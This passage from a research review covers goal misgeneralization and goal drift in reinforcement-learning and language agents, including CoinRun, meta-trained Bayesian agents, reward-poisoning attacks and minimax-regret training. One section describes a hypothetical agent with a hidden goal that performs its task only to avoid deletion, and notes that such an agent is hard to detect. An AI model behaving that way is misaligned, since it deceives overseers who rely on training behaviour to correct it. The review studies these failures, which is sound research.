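In the experiments so far, the inner reward shaped what the agent came to do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that an outer loop can also defeat an inner reward that a developer chose deliberately. Their motivating example is a news recommender rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives.

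A developer might try to prevent this by training the system only on immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from influencing the future. The incentive to influence users remains but is hidden from the learner. Krueger and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move to test whether the incentive stays hidden.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
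|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time the agent defects, it gains 0.5 now and loses 1 on the next move. A short-sighted agent should always defect, which is what the developer wants here. Cooperation would mean that the agent was accepting less now to get more later.

The inner loop learned only from immediate reward. For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly altered settings such as the learning rate. It ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

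Agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop but often did with it, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the rewards and the inner learning rule were the same. A second test gave a similar result. Learners had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the noise from the other on the next step. Ordinary learners guessed zero, but population-based training often produced learners that guessed above 0.5, which made the current prediction worse and the next one easier.

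Krueger and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner one. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than one. The second is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on its previous move too, so cooperators tend to be collecting the benefit of past cooperation when the outer loop compares scores. This correlation can lead to cooperation even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a common algorithm, was also set to count only immediate reward, and it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although only when the researchers chose starting conditions that made this possible.

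As a remedy, they also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its investment. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy didn't work in their simulation of a news service, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often when shown articles they liked. Population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in who used the service and what those users liked. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those with the outer loop changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was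 below. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result concerns only how much the outer loop increased it.

In that simulation, it was the users' interests that drifted. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had no internal objective that could drift, since each was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and population-based training could copy that number directly. The experiments show that a short-sighted inner reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not that the outer loop made anything unstable. If anything, the outer loop moved the agents more consistently towards what it was scoring.

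### Is a teaching reward only scaffolding?

Some rewards that exist to teach stop affecting the agent's behaviour once it has learned. Researchers call a bonus a shaping reward if it speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. In the example of the key, a developer could give the agent a reward of k for picking up the key and subtract k at the end of the day. An agent that adds up its rewards over a day would then gain nothing from picking up the key unless it also got a meal. Singh and colleagues point out that such a bonus is equivalent to giving the agent different initial expectations, which later experience replaces.

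They argue that the rewards in their own experiments differ from shaping rewards. A shaping reward for opening boxes would be useful only if it lasted through 10,000 steps without food. A shaping reward couldn't help the bird for long either, because the behaviour that is best according to its faulty model is what gets it stuck. A reward has to change behaviour permanently if the limitation it is meant to overcome is permanent.

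Evidence from animals also suggests that some rewards that help with learning last. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach it. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploration keeps its appeal even when it no longer leads to food, whereas its appeal should fade if animals had learned to value it only for the food. Children also begin exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn to associate it with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself.

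An agent therefore keeps a teaching reward after training if the reward remains part of the agent and still drives its learning or planning. The bird meets this condition because it consults its reward every time it plans, and animals meet it too. Many artificial agents don't, because the developer switches off the reward and freezes the weights before deploying them. The remaining policy may still go for keys, either out of habit or because it represents keys as a goal, and we can't determine which from the reward function alone. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun, which a later section covers, raise the same problem. If the developer instead drops the bonus for keys but lets the agent keep learning from meals, the agent should lose interest in keys wherever pursuing them means fewer meals, provided it sometimes tries leaving them alone.

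Some teaching rewards also fade without anyone removing them. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart, and when rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out of the room to no effect. The best reward penalized places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, so the bird took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. A bird with better senses would predict the room correctly, and the penalty would almost disappear. The bonus for variety doesn't depend on the limitation it makes up for in this way. If the bird in the three corridors could remember where it had already looked, it would still get the bonus and would probably keep visiting corridors it knew to be empty.

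## What goals meta-trained agents acquire

Memory-based meta-trained agents learn through a running memory while their weights stay fixed. So if such an agent switches from one target to another after training, the cause must lie in that memory.

### Learning with frozen weights

The usual design is a recurrent neural network, which passes its memory from each step to the next. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write one step as

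$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

Here a is the agent's last action, o is what it observed afterwards (including any reward), m is its memory, and π gives the probabilities of its possible next actions. The function f is the network, which stays the same throughout an episode.

During meta-training, the algorithm resets the network's memory at the start of each episode and gives the network no label identifying the task. The network can therefore do well only by inferring the task from what has happened so far in the episode.

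Ortega and colleagues show that a network that fully optimizes its average score over the training tasks behaves as if it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;\propto\;P(x_t \mid T, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;P(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

T is the task and x is what the agent observes at each step. Before the first observation, the probability of a task is how often it came up in training. The network doesn't have to calculate any of this explicitly, because training builds the results into its weights.

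Predicting the tosses of a biased coin is a simple case. If every bias is equally common in training, the ideal prediction after h heads in n tosses is that the next toss will be heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). An ideal predictor needs to store only the counts of heads and tails, so it ends in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states formed almost the same grid of counts.

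Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks whose best possible behaviour they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks on each task, with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of ideal agents, and networks that differed early in training converged on the same behaviour.

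Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories by learning a translation from one agent's states to the other's. Translating the network's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. They suspect the networks retain information the ideal agent discards, such as the order of the tosses. All of the tasks were small, and the result holds only if the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it. They warn that either condition may fail in more complex settings.

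### A changing target with a fixed goal

Suppose each maze has a north arm and a south arm. In half of the mazes north is the better arm, and in the other half south is. The better arm gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. An agent that goes north and gets a reward should update as follows:

$$P(\text{north better} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

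Each reward in the north quadruples the odds that north is the better arm, and each visit without a reward divides them by four. In the south, the effects are reversed. The agent gets the most reward by going to whichever arm is more likely to be better.

| Visit | Arm | Result | Probability that north is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | North | Reward | 0.80 |
| 2 | North | Reward | 0.94 |
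| 3 | North | Nothing | 0.80 |
| 4 | North | Nothing | 0.50 |
| 5 | North | Nothing | 0.20 |
| 6 | South | Reward | 0.06 |

The agent pursued the north arm for five visits and then left it, but only its belief about where to find reward had changed.

The example also shows that the earlier test, which reverses the evidence to see whether the agent switches back, needs to compare the agent with an ideal one. After visit 6, an ideal agent needs three results in favour of north before it prefers north again. If north had been better in 99% of training mazes, an ideal agent would start with odds of 99 to 1 and give up on north only after four empty visits in a row. Such an agent can look attached to the north arm when it only strongly expects north to be better. If an agent kept going north for forty empty visits, a strong expectation would no longer explain its behaviour.

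Erratic behaviour is not good evidence of changing values either. Ortega and colleagues describe agents that use Thompson sampling: they pick a task at random according to its current probability and act as if it were the true one. When north has a probability of 0.8, such an agent goes south one time in five. Picking again at every step can make its behaviour unstable. One remedy is to update only after a longer stretch of experience, such as an episode.

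Interpreting a meta-trained agent as having a fixed goal is informative only if the goal is simple and the agent responds to evidence roughly as an agent with that goal would. Frozen weights are a fixed rule that turns histories into actions, so any behaviour they produce fits some fixed goal if that goal can depend on the history in a complicated enough way.

### Misleading and unfamiliar evidence

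Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal only on average over the training tasks. Suppose that after training, someone moves the frequent rewards to a new east arm, so that north and south now each give a reward on only 20% of visits. An agent that is ideal for the training mazes assigns zero probability to east being the best arm, and no evidence can raise it. Each unrewarded visit to north or south makes it favour the other, so it will mostly go back and forth between them and never try east. It does this because none of its hypotheses is true, though it may look as if it can't settle on a goal.

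A real network might behave differently, because its response to unfamiliar input depends on how it generalizes. Ortega and colleagues add that minimizing average loss produces strategies that are "brittle under model uncertainty". A rare task barely affects the average, so training does little to make the network handle it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found fewer unintended goals when training instead aimed to limit the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable reward.

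False evidence can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong target. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that chooses actions from a record of its past actions and rewards. Its weights are fixed. An attacker alters some of the rewards the agent observes, but its score still depends on the true rewards.

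In the two-arm maze, suppose north is the better arm, with a reward on 80% of visits, and an attacker controls a fraction ε of visits, reporting every north visit as empty and every south visit as rewarded. The agent then observes a reward on 0.8(1 − ε) of its north visits. Once ε exceeds 0.375, this falls below half and the evidence favours south on average. The agent will come to prefer the worse arm even though its goal has not changed.

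Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the agent alongside a population of attackers to choose the best action from corrupted records. Under attack, it did better than standard algorithms for such choices, including some designed for corrupted rewards. It also coped with attackers that adapted to its behaviour. In the maze, such an agent would probably have to learn to change its target more slowly. If it expects an attacker to interfere with 30% of visits, always in favour of the worse arm, a reward in the north should multiply the odds on north by only about 1.3 instead of 4.

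### An agent that followed the wrong guide

A DeepMind agent went wrong even though none of its rewards were false. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order often moved through the same world, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent earned nothing for following the expert, but a separate training signal made its memory track the expert's position.

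In a small, flat world, the agent first wandered, then learned to follow an expert, and then learned to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally, it learned to find the route on its own by trial and error. When the researchers made the worlds larger as the agent improved, it never learned to do this and kept relying on the expert. The rule for earning reward was the same in both cases, so the choice of tasks helped determine which strategy the agent learned.

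The finished agent copied the expert faithfully. Every order could be completed in two equally rewarding directions, and in 1,000 trials the agent made all of its complete rounds in the direction it had been shown. But when the expert demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent repeated that route.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this agent with three partners that stayed for the whole episode: an expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 random seeds for each partner, in obstacle-filled worlds 32 metres across with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert, kept losing points, and did "far worse than a random policy". Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

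The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop. It also moved around obstacles competently throughout. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck.

This could be because the agent wants to follow its partner, or because it wants points and is certain that its partner knows the way. The second explanation is less plausible if the agent learns from its rewards as an ideal one would. Suppose it initially thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that its partner is wrong, and a penalty is 19 times as likely if the partner is wrong. After four penalties, it should be about 93% sure that the partner is wrong. An agent that kept following through many more penalties either had no such suspicion at the start or wasn't using its rewards to judge its partner. Training gave it little reason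 to suspect its partner or to use rewards to judge it, because the experts it met were nearly perfect.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that one memory neuron in the agent's network was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether it was gaining or losing a point. Others indicated whether the expert was present. This suggests that the network closely tracked sphere visits and the expert's presence, but other neurons could have tracked rewards.

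Whichever explanation is right, the goal was wrong but stable. The agent followed its partner in training and kept doing so when that became harmful. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a wider range of partners, including some that are clumsy or have different aims, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

### Language agents and inherited goals

Developers don't usually set out to meta-train language models, but Ortega and colleagues explain how meta-learning can arise unplanned. A network with limited memory that reads an endless stream of data must eventually return to an earlier memory state. Each return works like the start of a new episode with a new hidden task, so learning from the stream amounts to training on many tasks. Because nobody chose those tasks, it is hard to control what the network learns from them.

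A language model can also pick up an unintended goal from a few examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the intended goal, "ask for any unknown values", and the unintended one, "ask something before answering".

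*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether language agents keep an assigned goal over a long task when exposed to competing goals. All the agents drifted to some degree when a long task required them to adapt and the pressure was strong. The paper linked this drift to the agents' growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the text got longer.

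In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a fund in a simulated stock market. Its instructions were to maximize profit, but messages and news urged it to reduce emissions instead. No share served both aims. The drift score ranged from 0, with all the money in profitable shares, to 1, with all of it in low-emission ones. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably.

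The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps before handing its fund and full history to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had just resisted the same pressure, continued to drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

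This isn't strictly value drift, because the agents' weights never changed and a fresh conversation would start without the old trades. Perhaps the agent infers what it is supposed to do partly from its record, which includes 30 steps of low-emission investing. But several models stated the correct goal and still failed to act on it, which a change of belief doesn't explain well. In a version where the instructions called for low emissions for 32 steps and then profit, many put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. Unclear wording may also have contributed to such results. In the handover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings.

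An agent's history can also keep it from changing its goal when it should. In another experiment, researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

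Resistance to drift doesn't seem to be a single trait. When a user's message directly contradicted the system's instructions, the two GPT-5 models followed the instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, though it was prone to inheriting drift, and the Gemini models did very poorly despite resisting drift better elsewhere. Menon and colleagues used only ten random seeds per experiment in the stock market simulation, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier. An inherited history had quite a different effect in a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, so these rankings may not carry over to other kinds of work.

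### When the weights keep changing

By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained without meta-learning, whose weights do change. They trained 12 agents, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained copies of these on a second object, which produced another 96 agents. They tested each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first.

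To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore ranked the objects fairly consistently, even though nothing in their training required it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so the agents' biases partly determined what they came to value.

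After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first object, including features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly, and they learned to value the second object's other features less. The second stage changed what agents pursued, but it built on their old preferences instead of erasing them. A new reward caused this change, not selection for fast learning. Running the same two stages on agents first meta-trained on many objects could show whether that selection makes old preferences easier to displace.

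### Why fast learning is compatible with a fixed goal

The main objection to the drift argument is that selecting for learnability need not select against stable goals. An agent can learn quickly without changeable goals. If it has a long-term goal, it can learn each new task as a means to that goal, and it does better if it learns faster.

PlaNet, an agent that plans ahead, shows how learning and goals can be separate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses it to explain planning towards internally represented goals, which means consistently choosing actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. PlaNet learns three models, which estimate the current situation, predict what each action will lead to, and predict reward. It compares possible plans by their predicted reward. In principle, it could learn about a new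 maze by updating the first two models while the reward model stayed the same. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

The fixed goal might have nothing to do with the task. Imagine a maze agent that cares only about how many blue cups exist a year from now, and understands that the developer deletes agents with low scores. Let q be how much doing the task well raises its chance of being kept, D the number of extra cups it expects to bring about if it is kept, and b the number it could gain by ignoring the task now. It will do the task if

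$$qD > b$$

If q is 0.1 and D is 1,000, doing the task is worth 100 cups to the agent, so it won't stop to pick up a single cup in the maze. For an agent that cares only about cups in the current episode, D is zero, so it takes the cup and loses reward. Selection therefore works against the short-term goal but not the long-term one.

This version of the objection assumes that the agent knows how its training works, plans beyond the current episode and can do the extra reasoning without scoring worse. If that reasoning slowed it down, selection would favour an agent that simply wanted to do the task. None of the small networks in this section is known to reason this way. For them, the objection needs only the weaker claim that a fixed desire for reward, combined with changing beliefs, can handle every task.

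### Different goals with the same score

The objection shows that agents selected for learnability can have stable goals, but not that the selection produces those goals. Three maze agents with different goals could all get the same score in training.

| What the agent pursues | Why it scores well in training | What it does once selection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rewarded objects | The task is its goal | Keeps delivering rewarded objects |
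| Whatever its instructions or its partner indicate | The indications are correct | Follows them even when they are wrong |
| Blue cups | It expects deletion if it scores badly | Collects blue cups |

The first agent has internalized the outer objective, the second infers it from the situation, and the third complies for its own reasons. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish similar kinds of mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues imagine a similar pair of systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down. A developer couldn't tell the two apart by their behaviour in training.

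The networks trained by Mikulik and colleagues are a mild real example of this freedom. Separately trained networks converged on the same behaviour, but nothing in training forced them to discard unnecessary distinctions, such as the order of coin tosses, from memory. Ortega and colleagues note that different random starts can produce different internal structures. Remembering the order of coin tosses is far simpler than having a hidden goal, so this shows only that a score can determine behaviour without determining the internal structure that produces it.

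Selection for learnability also leaves goals free to change during training. If the third agent came to want red mugs instead of blue cups, its score needn't change, so selection would neither cause nor prevent the shift. Once the developer froze the weights, the agent would keep whatever goal it had then, though its memory could still change it.

The outer loop can distinguish these agents only when they behave differently. A partner that leads the wrong way would distinguish the first two, if the first agent responds to its rewards. The third is harder to detect because it will do the task whenever it believes its score still matters.

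## When varied training settles the goal and when it leaves it open

Goal misgeneralization usually begins with an ambiguity, as in the earlier mazes, where chasing red and chasing reward earned the same score. More varied training can remove the ambiguity, but only if it includes cases where pursuing each goal earns a different score. Adding a million more mazes with red rewards would not do that.

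### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

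The researchers repeated the training with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them, about 2,000, greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more reduced it further. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so they also worked out how often it would collect an invisible one. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin collected it slightly more often than that, so the coin may have influenced where they went.

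CoinRun's levels already varied in layout and enemies before anyone moved the coin, and this variety taught the agents to handle levels they had never seen. But running to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin in every level, so the variety didn't separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires variety that builds skill, because agents trained on too few levels tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail to do anything sensible elsewhere. Selecting for learnability on levels that differ only in layout would therefore make an agent better at pursuing whichever goal it acquired. The agent that followed a wrong guide was similarly trained in varied worlds with almost no bad guides.

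A little variety that separates the intended goal from a proxy isn't always enough to teach the goal. In another experiment, agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for it still brought them close to the cheese.

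When training leaves the goal open, the learner's own biases can settle it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young's agents mostly went by shape, although both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The bias therefore seems to depend on details that are hard to predict. It needn't vary from run to run, though, since Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random starts acquired the same kind of wrong goal.

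### Whether the agent has a goal at all

To count a failure as goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues require more than a low score. The agent's path must also be more probable for something that pursues a goal than for a device that reacts to its surroundings in a fixed way:

$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{pursues some goal}) > P(\text{path}\mid\text{fixed reactions})$$

They checked this definition on simulated paths through a grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-pursuer, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

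It is hard to name a single goal for the CoinRun agents. They had a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the policy's training. The critic gave high ratings to positions near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's rating had peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall the critic rated highly. If such an agent kept learning, its critic might gradually change what its policy pursued, even if the reward stayed the same.

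### Training on the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns the ambiguity into a theorem. Call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the unintended goal can be perfect on all the other levels, so its average score V satisfies

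$$V_{\text{unintended}} \ge V_{\text{best}} - \alpha$$

Real training stops short of the best score, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass. For example, if one level in 1,000 is distinguishing (α = 0.001) and training gets within 0.01 of the best score (ε = 0.01), the average score doesn't rule that agent out. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but whether training produces one depends on the learner's biases.

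The alternative is to minimize the agent's worst regret. Regret G on a level ℓ is the gap between the best possible score there and the score of the agent's policy π:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\ell}\,G(\pi,\ell),\qquad G(\pi,\ell)=V_{\text{best}}(\ell)-V(\pi,\ell)$$

In the example, the agent with the wrong goal has an average regret of at most 0.001, but its worst regret could be 1. By a second theorem, any agent within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best score on every mixture of levels. An ideal agent has zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, no matter how rare the distinguishing levels are.

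This guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level, which meta-trained agents usually can't. Suppose that in some mazes food is hidden in one of two arms and the agent gets a single try. No agent can then keep its worst regret below 0.5. Since only the worst case counts, an agent could also have a regret of 0.5 in mazes where the food is visible without raising its worst regret. The paper adds a term for this gap, which weakens the guarantee.

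The researchers tested both kinds of training with a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and measured the mouse's score on distinguishing levels only.

| Environment | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
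|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, ordinary training produced mice that scored well on the other levels, poorly on distinguishing ones, and well at the unintended goal.

The regret-based methods stored the levels on which the mouse had the highest estimated regret and trained on those. One method could reuse only levels it had drawn from the mixture, while the other, called ACCEL, also made altered copies of them. In most cases, both trained on distinguishing levels far more often than these occurred in the mixture. With the cheese in the corner, every version led to the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version, which combined ACCEL with an exact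 calculation of regret, led to the intended goal in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

An exact calculation requires solving every maze in advance. A practical estimate subtracts the mouse's current average score on a level from the best score recorded there. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels there had few chests, so the mouse rarely got a high score by luck, and the best recorded score stayed below what was possible.

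Training for longer was a poor substitute for training on better levels. With the cheese on a dish and 0.1% of levels distinguishing the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the dish, ordinary training slowly corrected the goal after 200 million steps. When the share of distinguishing levels was lower, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The learner's biases mattered too. The researchers had deliberately made the dish more conspicuous by repeating its position six times in the mouse's input. When they gave its position only once, like the cheese's, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

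A method can only choose distinguishing levels that it can reach. When the mixture contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if it could create them by altering other levels, for example by moving the cheese. The approach also assumes that the developer's reward is correct on these unusual levels. If it is wrong there, finding more of them would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

### Choosing levels by task learnability

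A curriculum can also choose levels by task learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate. The table compares four ways of scoring a level when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Each curriculum trains on the levels that score highest.

| Level | Chance of failure | Exact regret | Best past score minus current average | Task learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
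| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always failed now, solved once before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing levels by the chance of failure alone works badly. In the minimax study, a similar method filled about 80% of the store with impossible levels in most runs of the corner task, and the mice didn't learn to handle even ordinary levels.

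Exact regret and task learnability disagree about solvable levels that the agent always fails. Those levels would expose an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal. Exact regret ranks them highest, while task learnability ranks them with levels the agent has mastered. The practical regret estimate also misses a level the agent has never solved, but one early success is enough for it to detect the level.

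Ignoring levels the agent has no hope of solving makes sense for building skill. *No Regrets* found that two common regret estimates often favoured levels the robot had already mastered in a simulated navigation task. Choosing levels by learnability gave better results than existing methods in four sets of tasks. Its curriculum tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), and fills each training batch with half stored levels and half random ones.

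We can use these settings to estimate what would happen to rare distinguishing levels. If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, about five of the 5,000 will be. Suppose the agent has the wrong goal but solves each of the five half the time by accident. All five then enter the store, and distinguishing levels make up 0.3% of each batch, three times their natural share. If the agent never solves them, none enters the store, as long as 1,000 other levels have some learnability. They then appear only in the random half of the batch and make up 0.05% of the whole batch, half their natural share.

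This kind of curriculum should therefore help correct a wrong goal when the agent sometimes succeeds by luck, and slow the correction when it never does. CoinRun could contain both cases, since an agent running to the right would collect some coins near its path but might never touch one on a high ledge. This is an inference, and rerunning the cheese experiments with levels chosen by p(1 − p) would test it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* lists learnability-based curricula among the approaches that nobody had studied for this problem, and suggests they may help to the extent that they promote training on distinguishing levels.

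### When every attempt scores the same

The same blind spot can arise without any curriculum. Developers often train language models with group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. Attempt i, with reward r, gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

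where G is the number of attempts. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, every numerator is zero and the question has no effect on the model (in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). When rewards are 0 or 1 and attempts are independent, the chance of this is

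$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

The chance that all eight attempts at a question fail is under 1% if the model answers it correctly half the time, 43% if its success rate is 10%, and 85% if its success rate is 2%.

Suppose a model is trained to answer questions about documents, and the answer is in the first paragraph 99.9% of the time. The model may learn to find the answer wherever it is, or to pick something suitable from the first paragraph. The remaining 0.1% of questions distinguish these two habits. If a model with the second habit gets those questions right 2% of the time, only about 15 of every 100,000 training questions will both distinguish the habits and change the model. If it never gets them right, no questions will do both. Curricula such as the one in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* would also skip these questions most of the time, because a handful of attempts would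 usually give an estimated success rate of zero.

Changing the algorithm wouldn't entirely solve this. Write the success rate in terms of its log-odds z, which training adjusts:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

Task learnability is thus also the rate at which success responds to a small adjustment of z, and near p = 0 that rate is almost zero. A regret-based curriculum can identify a level that the agent always fails, but the agent still needs a lucky success there before it can learn anything from the reward. The curriculum helps by having the agent attempt that level more often. If a level makes up 0.1% of attempts and the agent solves it 2% of the time, the agent succeeds there once in 50,000 attempts across all levels. If the curriculum raises the level's share to half, it succeeds there once in 100. Lucky successes are common in a small maze, where even random wandering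 will find the cheese, but may be much rarer in a long programming task.

When the model never answers certain questions correctly, a developer could show it a correct answer or give it a hint. The model might also improve on these questions by learning from other questions. Without either, these questions don't change the model's goal, so they can leave it wrong or unsettled but can't make it drift.

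### How goals form during training

An agent's goal can change before it settles. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents through training on a simpler version of the corner task, set on an open 11 by 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was placed at random in 60% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest. They measured how strongly each part of the network responded when a given starting position became slightly more common. In the first two phases of training, the starting positions that mattered most were those with the cheese above the agent, to its left, or both, as it always is when it is in the corner. Other directions became important only as training approached the third phase, in which the agent learned to reach the cheese anywhere.

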